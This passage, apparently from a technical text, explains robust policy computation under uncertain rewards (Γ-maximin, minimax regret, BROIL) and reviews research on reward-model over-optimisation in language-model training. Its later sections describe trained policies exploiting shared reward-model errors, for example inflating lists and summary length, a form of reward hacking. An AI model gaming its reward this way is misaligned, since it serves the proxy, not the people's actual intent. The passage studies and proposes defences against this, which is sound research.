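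Dropping improbable candidates as a remedy requires the probabilities that a class without weights was meant to avoid. It also makes the decision depend heavily on where the boundary is drawn, because under Γ-maximin a candidate just inside it can rule out an action, while one just outside has no effect. Variational preferences avoid this abrupt cutoff, but someone still has to decide how implausible each candidate is.

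## Computing robust policies for sequential problems

The assistant at the desk has four actions, few enough to compare in a small table. A robot that chooses between two actions in each of 20 states has 2²⁰ deterministic policies, more than a million. A linear programme can still find the Γ-maximin policy quickly. Minimax regret is harder to compute, but the calculation also shows which question to ask the user next.

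### Visitation frequencies

The standard model of a sequential problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s, a), a distribution p₀ over starting states and a discount factor γ below 1. The next state depends only on the current state and action.

Suppose the assistant looks after a desk that starts full. Each day it can clear a full desk or leave it. A desk it clears is clear the next day and full again the day after. An assistant that always clears a full desk does so on days 0, 2, 4 and so on. With γ = 0.9, the discounted count of these days is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 5.26, and the discounted count of days when the desk is already clear is 4.74. These counts are the policy's visitation frequencies, written μ(s, a). For any policy they add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 here.

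As in the result on averaging, a policy's value is its visits times the rewards,

V(π, r) = Σ μ(s, a)·r(s, a) = μ·r,

which is linear in the rewards and also in the frequencies. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that a list of nonnegative numbers belongs to some policy exactly when it satisfies, for every state s′,

Σ_a μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ·Σ_{s,a} P(s, a, s′)·μ(s, a).

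The left side counts visits to s′, and the right side counts arrivals there. These flow constraints are linear, so the possible lists form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. We can turn any list back into a policy by dividing each μ(s, a) by the total for state s.

Two policies with the same frequencies have the same value under every reward function. For example, the assistant could flip a coin on the first day to decide whether to always clear a full desk or never clear it. On average it would clear the desk 2.63 times and leave it full 5 times. It would have the same frequencies if it instead cleared the desk with probability 2.63/7.63, or about 34%, each time the desk was full.

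### Γ-maximin as a linear programme

With K candidate reward functions r₁ to r_K, the Γ-maximin policy solves

maximise t, subject to t ≤ μ·r_i for every i, and the flow constraints on μ.

If the class is a polytope of reward functions, defined by linear constraints Cr ≤ d, we could use its corners as the candidates, but there may be too many to list. Linear programming duality lets us avoid listing them, because the lowest value of μ·r over the class equals the highest value of −d·y over all y ≥ 0 with Cᵀy = −μ. We can therefore maximise −d·y over μ and y together. In the earlier case of ten ranges and 1,024 corners, y has 20 entries.

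The problem is simpler still if the reward for each state and action has its own range, independent of the others. Visitation frequencies are never negative, so in the worst case every reward is at its lower limit. The Γ-maximin policy is then an ordinary optimal policy for those lower limits.

With a single reward function, some deterministic policy is always optimal, because a linear expression reaches its highest value at a corner of the polytope and the corners are deterministic policies. The worst case over several reward functions can be highest between corners, so the best policy may have to randomise. Grand-Clément's example, with one state and two actions, resembles the robot in the kitchen and the hall. One candidate reward function gives 1 point for the first action only, and the other gives 1 point for the second only. An agent that always takes the same action guarantees 0. If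 it takes the first action with probability x, it guarantees min(x, 1−x)/(1−γ), which is highest at x = ½ and equals 5 there when γ = 0.9. An agent that acts many times can also hedge without randomising, by alternating between the actions, which guarantees 4.74 for the same γ.

If the class of reward functions is closed, bounded and convex, the Γ-maximin policy is also optimal for a single worst reward function in the class. Finding that function is not enough to find the policy, because other policies may be optimal for it too. If the class in the example includes all mixtures of the two candidates, the worst reward function gives each action a reward of ½, so every policy is equally good under it.

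The Γ-maximin policy can also depend on where the agent starts, as another of Grand-Clément's examples shows. An agent acts once, in state A or state B, and an unknown number t lies between 0 and 1. In A, one action is worth 1 − t and the other −1. In B, one action is worth 0 and the other 2t − 1. An agent that always starts in B should take the action worth 0. If it is equally likely to start in either state, it should choose at random in B, because the uncertain action there is worth more when t is high, which is when the better action in A is worth less. This raises its worst-case expected value from 0 to 0.25.

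Robust Bayes also allows uncertain probabilities, which make the problem much harder because the flow constraints contain P, so the polytope changes with the probability model. The usual remedy is *rectangularity*, the assumption that the probabilities in one state put no limits on those in another. If the class also meets a convexity condition, the worst case can then be found state by state. Using a proof found by OpenAI's ChatGPT, Grand-Clément shows that without that condition, even finding the worst case of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every such problem.

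### Minimax regret as a game

The main algorithms for minimax regret with uncertain rewards date from around 2010. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2009, treat the problem as a game. The agent picks a policy with frequencies μ. An adversary then picks a reward function r from the class and a rival policy with frequencies ν, so as to make the agent's regret as large as possible:

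min over μ of max over ν and r of (r·ν − r·μ).

The term r·ν multiplies two unknowns, so the problem is not a linear programme. According to Oh and Kim's *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012), Huan Xu and Shie Mannor proved in 2009 that it is NP-hard.

Solving the problem state by state would let the adversary choose a different reward function in each state, even though the owner has only one. Suppose one owner has two identical desks, and the assistant discards everything on one and boxes the papers on the other. Its total regret is 0.30 under the pair (0.3, 0.6), 0.25 under (0.7, 0.1) and less at the other corners. If the adversary could choose a different pair for each desk, the total could reach 0.55. Discarding half the papers on both desks, which has a largest regret of 0.33, would then wrongly look safer.

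Regan and Boutilier's algorithm keeps a short list of threats, each a reward function with a rival policy, and repeats three steps:

1. A linear programme, the *master problem*, finds the policy whose largest regret against the listed threats is smallest.
2. The *subproblem* searches the whole class for the threat that gives this policy the most regret.
3. If that regret is no larger than the master problem's answer, the policy is optimal. Otherwise the algorithm adds the new threat to the list and returns to step 1.

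The desk fits this method because expected utility is linear in w and (1−w)·q, and the possible values of these two numbers form a four-sided polygon. Suppose the algorithm starts with boxing. The subproblem finds a regret of 0.25 under (0.7, 0.1), with discarding everything as the rival. Against this threat alone, the master problem's solution is to discard everything, with zero regret. The subproblem then finds a regret of 0.30 under (0.3, 0.6), with boxing as the rival. Against both threats, the best policy is the random choice we found earlier, with a largest regret of 0.136. The subproblem finds no larger regret for this policy, so the algorithm stops.

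The master problem includes only some of the threats, so its value is never higher than the lowest maximum regret any policy can achieve. The subproblem gives the current policy's true maximum regret. No other policy can reduce that regret by more than the gap between these two values. In 20 random problems with ten states and five actions, the gap shrank quickly in the early rounds, so an agent short of time could stop early.

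Solving the subproblem takes most of the computing time, because it describes the rival policy with a yes-or-no variable for every state and action. Regan and Boutilier also try letting these variables take fractional values, which turns the subproblem into a linear programme. This is much faster and kept the average error in minimax regret well under 10%, but the algorithm may no longer reach the exact answer.

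### Listing the possible rivals

The strongest rival under any reward function is the best policy for that function, so the adversary needs to consider only policies that are best under some member of the class. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, call these policies "nondominated", whereas we have called them E-admissible. The two conditions agree here, apart from ties, because the transition probabilities are known, the class of rewards is convex and policies may randomise.

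With a complete list of such rivals, the subproblem becomes one small linear programme per rival. In problems with three to seven states and five actions, this took roughly a tenth as long as the earlier method.

Regan and Boutilier start the list with the best policy for an arbitrary reward function. For each policy on the list, they change its action on a single visit to one state and check whether the result beats every listed policy under some reward function in the class. If it does, they add the best policy for that reward function. The list is complete when no such change passes this check.

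The length of the list depends mainly on how many numbers the reward function leaves open. These are averages for problems with 64 states:

| Unknown numbers in the reward function | Policies on the list | Time to build it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The number of states matters much less. In another set of problems with two unknown numbers, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 lengthened the list only from about 3 policies to 11. A fairly large problem is therefore manageable when only a few trade-offs are uncertain, but not when every state has its own unknown reward.

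Oh and Kim found a faster way to build the list. Each policy on it is best in one region of the space of reward functions. For the desk there are two regions, one for discarding everything and one for boxing, and they meet where (1−w)·q = 0.4w. Their algorithm starts in one region and crosses each of its borders to find the neighbouring regions, so its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the list. They also tested a version that follows random straight lines through the space and collects the policies that are best along them. On a problem with 64 states and about 10,700 policies on the full list, this version came within 1% of the true minimax regret in 33 seconds, using about 840 policies. A shortened version of Regan and Boutilier's method took 243 seconds to come within 5%.

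Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, bound the extra regret that can result from using an incomplete list of policies. If some listed policy comes within ε of the best possible value under every reward function, the policy chosen using the list has a maximum regret at most 2ε above the lowest achievable. Their algorithm adds policies for the reward functions where the best listed policy falls furthest short of the best possible value. In one set of tests, 500 policies cut this shortfall to less than 1% of its initial size.

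### Choosing the next question

Regan and Boutilier mainly wanted to spare users from specifying a whole reward function. After each calculation, the user says whether the reward for one state and action is at least b, the midpoint of the range still possible for that reward. The user can also answer by choosing between a certain outcome and a gamble. Either answer halves the range. The system then recalculates minimax regret and stops once the regret is low enough.

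The system chooses which state and action to ask about by multiplying the width of each reward's range by how often the current policy or its rival visits that state and takes that action. It asks about the pair with the largest product. A reward that neither policy ever collects gets a weight of zero, however uncertain it is.

At the desk, the largest regrets came from the pairs (0.3, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.1). Learning whether w is above or below 0.5 would rule out one of these pairs and reduce minimax regret from 0.136 to 0.071 if w is above, or to 0.100 if it is below. Learning whether q is above or below 0.35 would reduce it to 0.111 or 0.083. Asking about w is therefore slightly better in the worst case.

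In simulations with ten states and five actions (50 unknown rewards), the system needed fewer than 100 questions on average to prove that its policy was optimal. It usually found a near-optimal policy in fewer than 50. At the end, the ranges of possible rewards still had 68% of their original total width. Always asking about the widest range reduced the total width to 16%, but lowered regret more slowly.

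A larger test, on dividing computing resources between two servers, had 90 states, ten actions and 900 unknown rewards. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the rewards. When Γ-maximin guided the questions instead, they covered 68% of the rewards, and the resulting policies had higher regret. One likely reason is that when the rewards' ranges are independent, the Γ-maximin policy depends only on the lower limits, so an answer that lowers an upper limit does not change the policy.

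The simulated users always answered correctly, but a real user's mistake could permanently remove the true reward function from the class. Regan and Boutilier also warn that people may confuse the immediate reward of a state with its usefulness for reaching other good states. For instance, someone might rate an empty box highly because it makes tidying easier, and the system would then count that benefit twice.

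### Averaging over the worst cases

Both rules treat every reward function in the class alike, however improbable it is. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, instead start from a posterior distribution over reward functions. Their method, BROIL, maximises

λ·E[V(π, R)] + (1−λ)·CVaR_α[V(π, R)],

where R is the uncertain reward function and λ is between 0 and 1. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is a measure from finance. At level α, it is the average value over the worst 1 − α of the probability, so with α = 0.95 it averages over the worst 5%. At λ = 1 the method maximises the ordinary average.

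Suppose the posterior gives each corner of the desk class a probability of 0.25, and α = 0.5. Discarding everything has an average value of 0.325. Its two worst values are −0.12 and 0.23, so its CVaR is 0.055. Boxing has an average of 0.300 and a CVaR of 0.18. The assistant should therefore box the papers unless λ is above 5/6.

For N sampled reward functions r_i with probabilities p_i, Brown and colleagues give a linear programme:

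maximise λ·Σ p_i v_i + (1−λ)·[σ − Σ p_i z_i/(1−α)]

subject to v_i = μ·r_i, z_i ≥ σ − v_i, z_i ≥ 0, and the flow constraints on μ.

Here v_i is the policy's value under r_i, σ is a threshold optimised by the programme, and z_i is the amount by which v_i falls short of σ. At the best threshold, the expression in square brackets equals the CVaR. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states on a laptop in a few hundred seconds.

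CVaR is also a worst case over a class of priors. Consider every prior q that gives each reward function at most 1/(1−α) times its posterior probability, so that q_i ≤ p_i/(1−α). For any such prior and any threshold σ,

Σ q_i v_i = σ − Σ q_i(σ − v_i) ≥ σ − Σ q_i z_i ≥ σ − Σ p_i z_i/(1−α),

with z_i equal to the shortfall, or to 0 if there is none. The average value under q is therefore never below the CVaR. It equals the CVaR when q gives the worst reward functions as much probability as it may, until the total reaches 1. At the desk with α = 0.5, q can double each corner's probability, so the worst prior puts one half on each of the two corners with w = 0.3.

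The same argument applies to the whole BROIL objective. Mixing such a prior with the posterior, with weights 1 − λ and λ respectively, gives a prior whose density is between λ and λ + (1−λ)/(1−α) times that of the posterior. BROIL is therefore Γ-maximin over a density-ratio class. With λ = 0.5 and α = 2/3, the bounds are half and twice the posterior density, the same ratios Lavine used. Since each prior is equivalent to its mean reward function, the BROIL policy is also the Γ-maximin policy for a polytope of mean reward functions.

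This class excludes any reward function that has zero posterior probability, and it depends on the assumed model of human error. A worst-case rule over this class, like any worst-case rule, also needs a common scale for the reward functions.

### Tests of BROIL

One test concerns a machine that ages through four states. Replacing its parts is expensive, while doing nothing usually costs little but occasionally costs a great deal. A policy that maximises the mean reward never replaces the parts. With λ = 0 and α = 0.99, BROIL always replaces them in the oldest state and sometimes replaces them in the two states before it. Intermediate settings of λ reduce the average value slightly but greatly improve the worst 1% of cases.

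In another test, the agent sees one demonstration on a grid of white and red cells. The demonstrator avoids red but never visits one corner, so the agent cannot tell whether a shortcut from there through red cells would be acceptable. The policy optimized for the mean reward takes the shortcut. A version of BROIL, which measures each policy against the demonstrator's, avoids red when λ is low. An older maximin method, LPAL, also avoids red but wanders, because it tries to match how often the demonstrator visited each kind of cell.

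BROIL did better than LPAL and a risk-neutral method on both average value and CVaR. However, Brown and colleagues scored all the methods on the same posterior that BROIL had optimised its policy against, so this result does not show which policy would serve a real demonstrator best.

Linear programmes need a list of states and known transition probabilities, which most robots do not have. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removes both requirements by using a policy-gradient method, which tries out a policy and then makes its more successful actions more likely. The method scores each trial under all the sampled reward functions. It multiplies the influence of the reward functions under which the policy does worst by λ + (1−λ)/(1−α), and the influence of the rest by λ. These factors are the density limits of the class,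 so each update improves the policy against its current worst prior.

In a navigation test, crossing a grey area had an average reward of 5 but a 5% chance of a reward of −500. The robot drove straight through the area at high values of λ and went almost entirely around it at low ones. At λ = 0, training became unstable, and the resulting policy had both a worse average value and a worse CVaR than the policy for λ = 0.2.

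Javed and colleagues also trained agents from a few comparisons between demonstrations. They used three comparisons to teach a robot to collect rubbish and five to teach a robot arm to reach a target. The demonstrations for the arm gave no information about one region.

| Average result per episode | Robust policy | Mean reward | Most likely reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of rubbish collected | 8.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
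| Arm: steps in the unknown region | 1.7 | 13.5 | 28.4 |
| Arm: steps at the target | 102 | 94.5 | 16.8 |

The mean reward function gave about as much reward for being in the safe area as for collecting rubbish, so the robot gained little by collecting any. Many of the sampled reward functions penalised being in the safe area, and the robust policy could do well under those only by collecting rubbish. The robust arm's small lead in steps at the target means little because its results varied so much between episodes, but it clearly spent less time in the unknown region than the arm trained on the most likely reward. In a boxing video game, the robust agent scored 23.9, while none of the five other methods scored above 1.7.

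These comparisons somewhat favour the robust method, because Javed and colleagues report the best λ for the rubbish and boxing tests. Their values are 0.8 for rubbish, 0.15 for the arm and 0.3 for boxing. A designer who could not test against the true reward would have little guidance in choosing λ.

### What has followed

Ordinary training can also make a policy robust to changes in the reward function. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for choosing actions less predictably. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that this is equivalent to maximising the worst case over reward functions that are not much lower than the given one. The worst case is set by an adversary who knows the policy and can lower the rewards of its most frequent actions, so it helps to spread the choices out. But the form of the bonus,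 rather than evidence about what people want, determines this class of reward functions, and the class may leave out the ones that matter most.

For language models, Wang and colleagues apply minimax regret to a class of reward distributions close to the proxy reward. They measure closeness by Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Only mean rewards affect the choice, so the problem reduces to a much smaller one over a set of possible mean rewards for each prompt. Their algorithm corrects the reward during training and needs no explicit penalty for moving away from the original model.

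Research on asking users questions has moved towards learning their whole utility functions. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if utility functions are only assumed to increase with each objective, finding the outcome with the highest total utility can require an amount of information exponential in the number of objectives, even with only two people. They therefore assume linear utilities. The second phase of their method rules out candidate outcomes, and the expected number of questions it needs has a proven upper bound. In simulations with noisy answers, the combined method had 30% lower error than a recent competitor that needs about as many questions.

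Regan and Boutilier's system asks fewer questions because it stops as soon as it finds a policy that is good enough for the current problem. The remaining uncertainty is harmless for that problem but may matter if the environment changes. Zilberstein and colleagues want a utility function that remains usable when medical practice or the supply of donor hearts changes, which justifies asking about trade-offs that do not affect today's decision.

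## Tests on language models trained from human feedback

To train a language model from human feedback, developers usually fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers, using the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. The reward model is typically a language model altered to output a single number, and it serves as the proxy reward. Developers optimise it in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n answers from the language model and keep the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning, often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), they change the language model so that it gives highly rewarded answers more often.

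Either way, the new policy moves away from the original model. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the ratio of an answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the original model, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the new policy's answers. For best-of-n sampling the distance is about log n − (n−1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a distance of about 5.9. Many developers subtract a multiple of this distance, called a KL penalty, from the reward.

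### Over-optimisation

The standard experiment on optimising a reward model too hard comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the necessary numbers, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of the people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers fitted smaller proxies to them. As they optimised a proxy, its own reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

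d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and d(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

Selecting outputs that the proxy overrates by chance would not alone explain the fall in gold reward. If the proxy equalled the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, the gold reward would rise by half as much as the proxy and would never drop. Either some errors must grow as the policy produces less familiar outputs, or the noise must have a different distribution. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn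 that this may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

s·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

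where s is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K the KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 0.01, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only 37%. The bound also suggests how far to optimise. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), the comparisons cannot support any further gain. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best gain grew about as slowly as the theory predicts. These tests selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy.

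Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. The trained model still implies a reward, because the difference in reward between two answers is proportional to the difference in how much training has changed their log-probabilities. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in methods of this kind too, and Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results well.

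### Ensembles as a finite class

An ensemble is a set of reward models fitted to the same task, usually from different random starting points. It is a finite class of reward functions, so developers need a rule for combining its members' rewards. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three rules: the mean of the rewards, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance.

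In the earlier example, where eight of ten reward models give an answer 1 and two give it 0, the variance is 0.16, so the third rule with λ = 0.5 gives 0.72. If λ is above 5, the score is negative, and the rule ranks the answer below one to which all ten models give 0. That second answer is dominated, since eight models score it lower than the first and two score them equally. Hahami and colleagues show that their exponential rule reduces to the variance penalty when the rewards are normally distributed. The exponential rule itself never scores an answer below its lowest reward, so the error here comes from the approximation. They also show that a variance estimate from five models has a typical error of about 71%.

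Taking the minimum separately for each answer, as developers do, is more pessimistic than Γ-maximin over the same ensemble. Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often, and one reward model rates them 1 and 0 while the other rates them 0 and 1. The policy's expected reward is 0.5 under either model, so its worst case under Γ-maximin is 0.5, but the minimum for each answer is 0. As in the example of the two identical desks, taking separate minimums lets an adversary switch reward functions partway.

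Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons in some runs, because people disagree at about that rate. Each ensemble had five members. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, all three rules outperformed a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The gold reward never declined when they used the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did decline with the mean when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but removed it only with a small added KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

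Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*. They used human comparisons and tested two kinds of ensemble. In one, the members started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the random seed for the final training. In the other, the members were also pretrained with different seeds. All the reward models were about equally accurate on familiar answers, but two with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Varying the pretraining improved results in a summarising task. A larger reward model rated the chosen answer above one from the original policy 85.3% of the time when a single reward model was used to choose it, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its pretraining and 90% with one that did not.

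The minimum did worse overall than the other rules in these tests, and the mean was usually at or near the top. One difficulty with the minimum is that each reward model has an arbitrary zero for each prompt, so moving one model's zero can change which answer the minimum favours. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a term to the fitting objective that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each comparison towards zero, which fixes a common zero by convention.

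Ensembles also failed whenever all their members made the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues reported three cases in which every member gave high scores to flawed outputs. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, about half its answers were lists, compared with 8% in the human data. Summaries doubled in length when the training goal was quality, and became short and vague when the goal was factual accuracy.

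Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why a larger ensemble would not have solved this. Suppose each reward model's error is the sum of a shared part c and an independent part u. With J models,

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

average disagreement = Var(u)·(J−1)/J.

If the shared error c and the models' independent errors each have a variance of 1, the mean's error has a variance of 1.2 with five models and 1.01 with a hundred. The models' disagreement does not depend on c, so penalizing it cannot discourage a policy from exploiting the shared error. Nor can anyone detect that error from the rewards alone, because adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves the rewards unchanged. In robust Bayes terms, the true reward function is outside the class.

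Other work changes how developers build the class of reward functions. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) trains one network with three output layers instead of three networks. This reached a similar gold reward with fewer computing resources. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a method for rewards that are weighted sums of features. The method takes the worst case over a continuous class, which contains every reward whose weights lie in a confidence region around the best estimate. Eisenstein and colleagues object that such regions cover only the uncertainty from having few comparisons, not the chance that the pretrained features are wrong. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the same kind of pessimism to training without a reward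 model. In its motivating example, ordinary training would choose an action with a slightly higher estimated reward over one whose reward is much less uncertain.

### When the class consists of different people

Different groups of users can also have different reward functions, in which case Γ-maximin over the groups maximises the average reward of the worst-off group. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies this idea to direct preference optimisation. It adds each person's group to the prompt and minimises the largest group loss, where a group's loss measures how badly the policy accounts for that group's comparisons. In its tests, the worst-served groups did better than under ordinary training, and losses differed less between groups.

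A group can have a high loss without being badly served, though. If its members often contradict each other, their loss will be high whatever the policy does, and the rule may concentrate on them with little effect. Measuring each group's loss relative to the lowest loss achievable for that group would avoid this. Planners often prefer regret to the plain worst case for the same reason.

Disagreement between people has the same mathematical form as uncertainty about one person's values, but it calls for different treatment. Suppose q = 0.35. Discarding everything on the desk is worth 0.055 to a careful owner and 0.595 to a tidy one, while boxing it is worth 0.18 and 0.42. If the desk has one owner and the assistant doesn't know which kind, it can phone to find out and then do what is best for that owner. If the two share the desk, phoning doesn't resolve the conflict, because both utility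 functions are correct. Whatever the assistant does, one of them will get less than they could have had.

The reason for attending to the lowest value also differs. With two real people, it is fair to the careful one, who would get almost nothing from discarding, while with two guesses about one person, it protects against guessing wrong. More comparisons can rule out a wrong guess, but they cannot remove a real disagreement between a minority and the majority. An ensemble fitted to everyone's comparisons together may represent only the majority's view, so agreement among its members is not evidence that people agree.

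### Training against regret

Wang and colleagues start from a single proxy reward and build the class around it. Since only mean rewards matter, they can describe the class for each prompt by a simple condition. If the proxy gives the possible answers rewards r̂₁, r̂₂ and so on, the class contains every list of rewards s with

Σ |s_i − r̂_i| ≤ δ.

An adversary may thus change the rewards by a total of up to δ, the ambiguity budget. To cause regret, it does best to spend the whole budget on raising one answer. Raising answer i by δ adds δ to what a policy could earn by always giving that answer, but only δπ_i to what the agent earns, where π_i is the probability with which the agent gives it. The largest regret is therefore

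max over i of {r̂_i − π·r̂ + δ(1 − π_i)},

and the greatest threat comes from a good answer that the agent seldom gives.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with proxy rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0.2, and δ = 0.5. An agent that always gives the first answer could have a regret of 0.8 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.30, because the second might be worth 1.3. The best policy gives the first answer with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3, which reduces the largest regret to 0.21.

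Wang and colleagues call the solution "water-filling". Each answer has a level, r̂_i − δπ_i, which falls as the agent gives the answer more often. The policy lowers the highest levels until they meet at a threshold t, here 0.65, and answers that start below t get zero probability. Each answer that starts above t, except the best one, gets probability (r̂_i − t)/δ, and the best answer gets the rest. In this example, t is the level at which the probabilities add up to 1. If the gaps between the best answer and the others above that level add up to more than δ, the solution uses a higher threshold and gives the leftover probability to the best answer.

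An agent that maximises its worst-case value faces a different adversary, which lowers the reward of the answer the agent gives most often. The agent's worst-case value is π·r̂ − δ·max π_i. The table compares the two policies.

| Budget δ | Probabilities under minimax regret | Probabilities under worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | one third each |

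Both agents always give the proxy's top answer until δ exceeds 0.2, the proxy's margin between its top two answers. The worst-case agent then jumps to giving those two answers equally often, because its penalty depends only on the largest probability and not on which answer has it. The regret-minimising agent shifts probability away from the top answer gradually and keeps favouring answers that the proxy ranks higher.

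A language model has far too many possible answers to list, so Wang and colleagues turn the solution into a bonus for use in training. The reward for answer i becomes

r̂_i + δ·k_i, with k_i proportional to exp((r̂_i − δπ_i)/τ),

where the k_i add up to 1 over all possible answers. The bonus goes mainly to answers with a high proxy reward that the policy rarely gives. In the example, an agent that always gives the first answer has levels of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. With τ close to 0, the second answer gets the whole bonus and its reward rises from 0.8 to 1.3, so training makes it more common. A larger τ spreads the bonus more widely. This moves further from the exact solution but makes the bonus easier to estimate from a sample.

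The rest of the training follows an existing algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It is unrelated to the group-robust method above, which has the same abbreviation. For each prompt, GRPO draws several answers (16 here) and reinforces those that score above the batch average. Complete answers have tiny probabilities, so Wang and colleagues rescale them to add up to 1 within each batch. As a result, the algorithm only approximates the problem they solved. In their preferred version, the budget also grows with the KL divergence from the original model, since the proxy is likely to be less accurate on answers unlike those it learned from.

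### Results

The policy in the main test was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters. The proxy reward model had 184 million parameters, and a separate, larger reward model served as the judge. The proxy's and judge's rankings matched on 85.7% of answer pairs. Wang and colleagues ran every method with five random seeds and no KL penalty, and measured improvement over the original model on prompts not used in training. The table gives each method's highest gain in judge score, with the gain in proxy score and the KL divergence at that point.

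| Method | Judge's gain | Proxy's gain | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-robust, spread bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| Regret-robust, bonus to one answer | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

The more elaborate version of regret-robust training did best. The simpler version, which gives the whole bonus to one sampled answer, did slightly worse than PPO and GRPO, whose only protection against errors in the proxy is limits on the size of each update. Two other published remedies for over-optimisation also did worse than PPO and GRPO, with gains of 0.96 and 0.87.

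Training for the worst-case value came last. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive pessimism. The rule penalises the policy for concentrating on any answer, even one that is better than the rest under most reward functions in the class, so it gives up improvements that the proxy had correctly scored higher. When the rule uses regret instead, uncertainty that affects all policies equally cancels out, as in the power-station example.

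Excess caution is probably only part of the explanation, because a policy that was merely too cautious should also have gained less on the proxy. At their peaks, the worst-case policy and the best regret-robust policy had almost the same proxy gain and were about equally far from the original model, but the regret-robust policy gained nearly twice as much according to the judge. The worst-case policy evidently found answers that the proxy overrated more, which the theory does not predict. Its budget was also fixed, while the best regret-robust policy's budget grew during training.

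Wang and colleagues also prove that if the proxy ranks the answers to a prompt correctly, even if its scores are wrong, the regret-robust policy has at least as high a true value as the worst-case policy with the same budget. They prove this by showing that the regret-robust policy gives at least as much probability to the best answer, to the best two together, and so on. In the example with δ = 0.5, the regret-robust policy gives the best answer 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the worst-case policy.

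The theorem compares two cautious policies when the proxy ranks the answers correctly. Caution is unnecessary in that case, because an agent should always give the top answer, as it would if it maximised the proxy. If the second answer is actually better, the worst-case policy does better than the regret-robust one, because it gives that answer 50% of the time instead of 30%. The argument for regret-robust training therefore depends on proxies being mostly right, and only experiments can show whether real proxies are right often enough.

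### How far the evidence goes

The advantage of robustness depended on the quality of the proxy. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with a weaker proxy, which agreed with the judge on 73.6% of pairs, and a stronger one, which agreed on 95.2%. Over-optimisation was most visible with the weaker proxy. All the methods gave similar results with the stronger one.

The policy was small by current standards, and its answers were limited to 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words. The ensembles may also have been at a disadvantage. Their five members were small networks of different kinds, unlike the single proxy that the other methods used, so their low scores may be due more to those networks than to averaging or penalising disagreement. Coste and colleagues compared ensembles with single reward models of the same size and found a clear benefit from ensembles.

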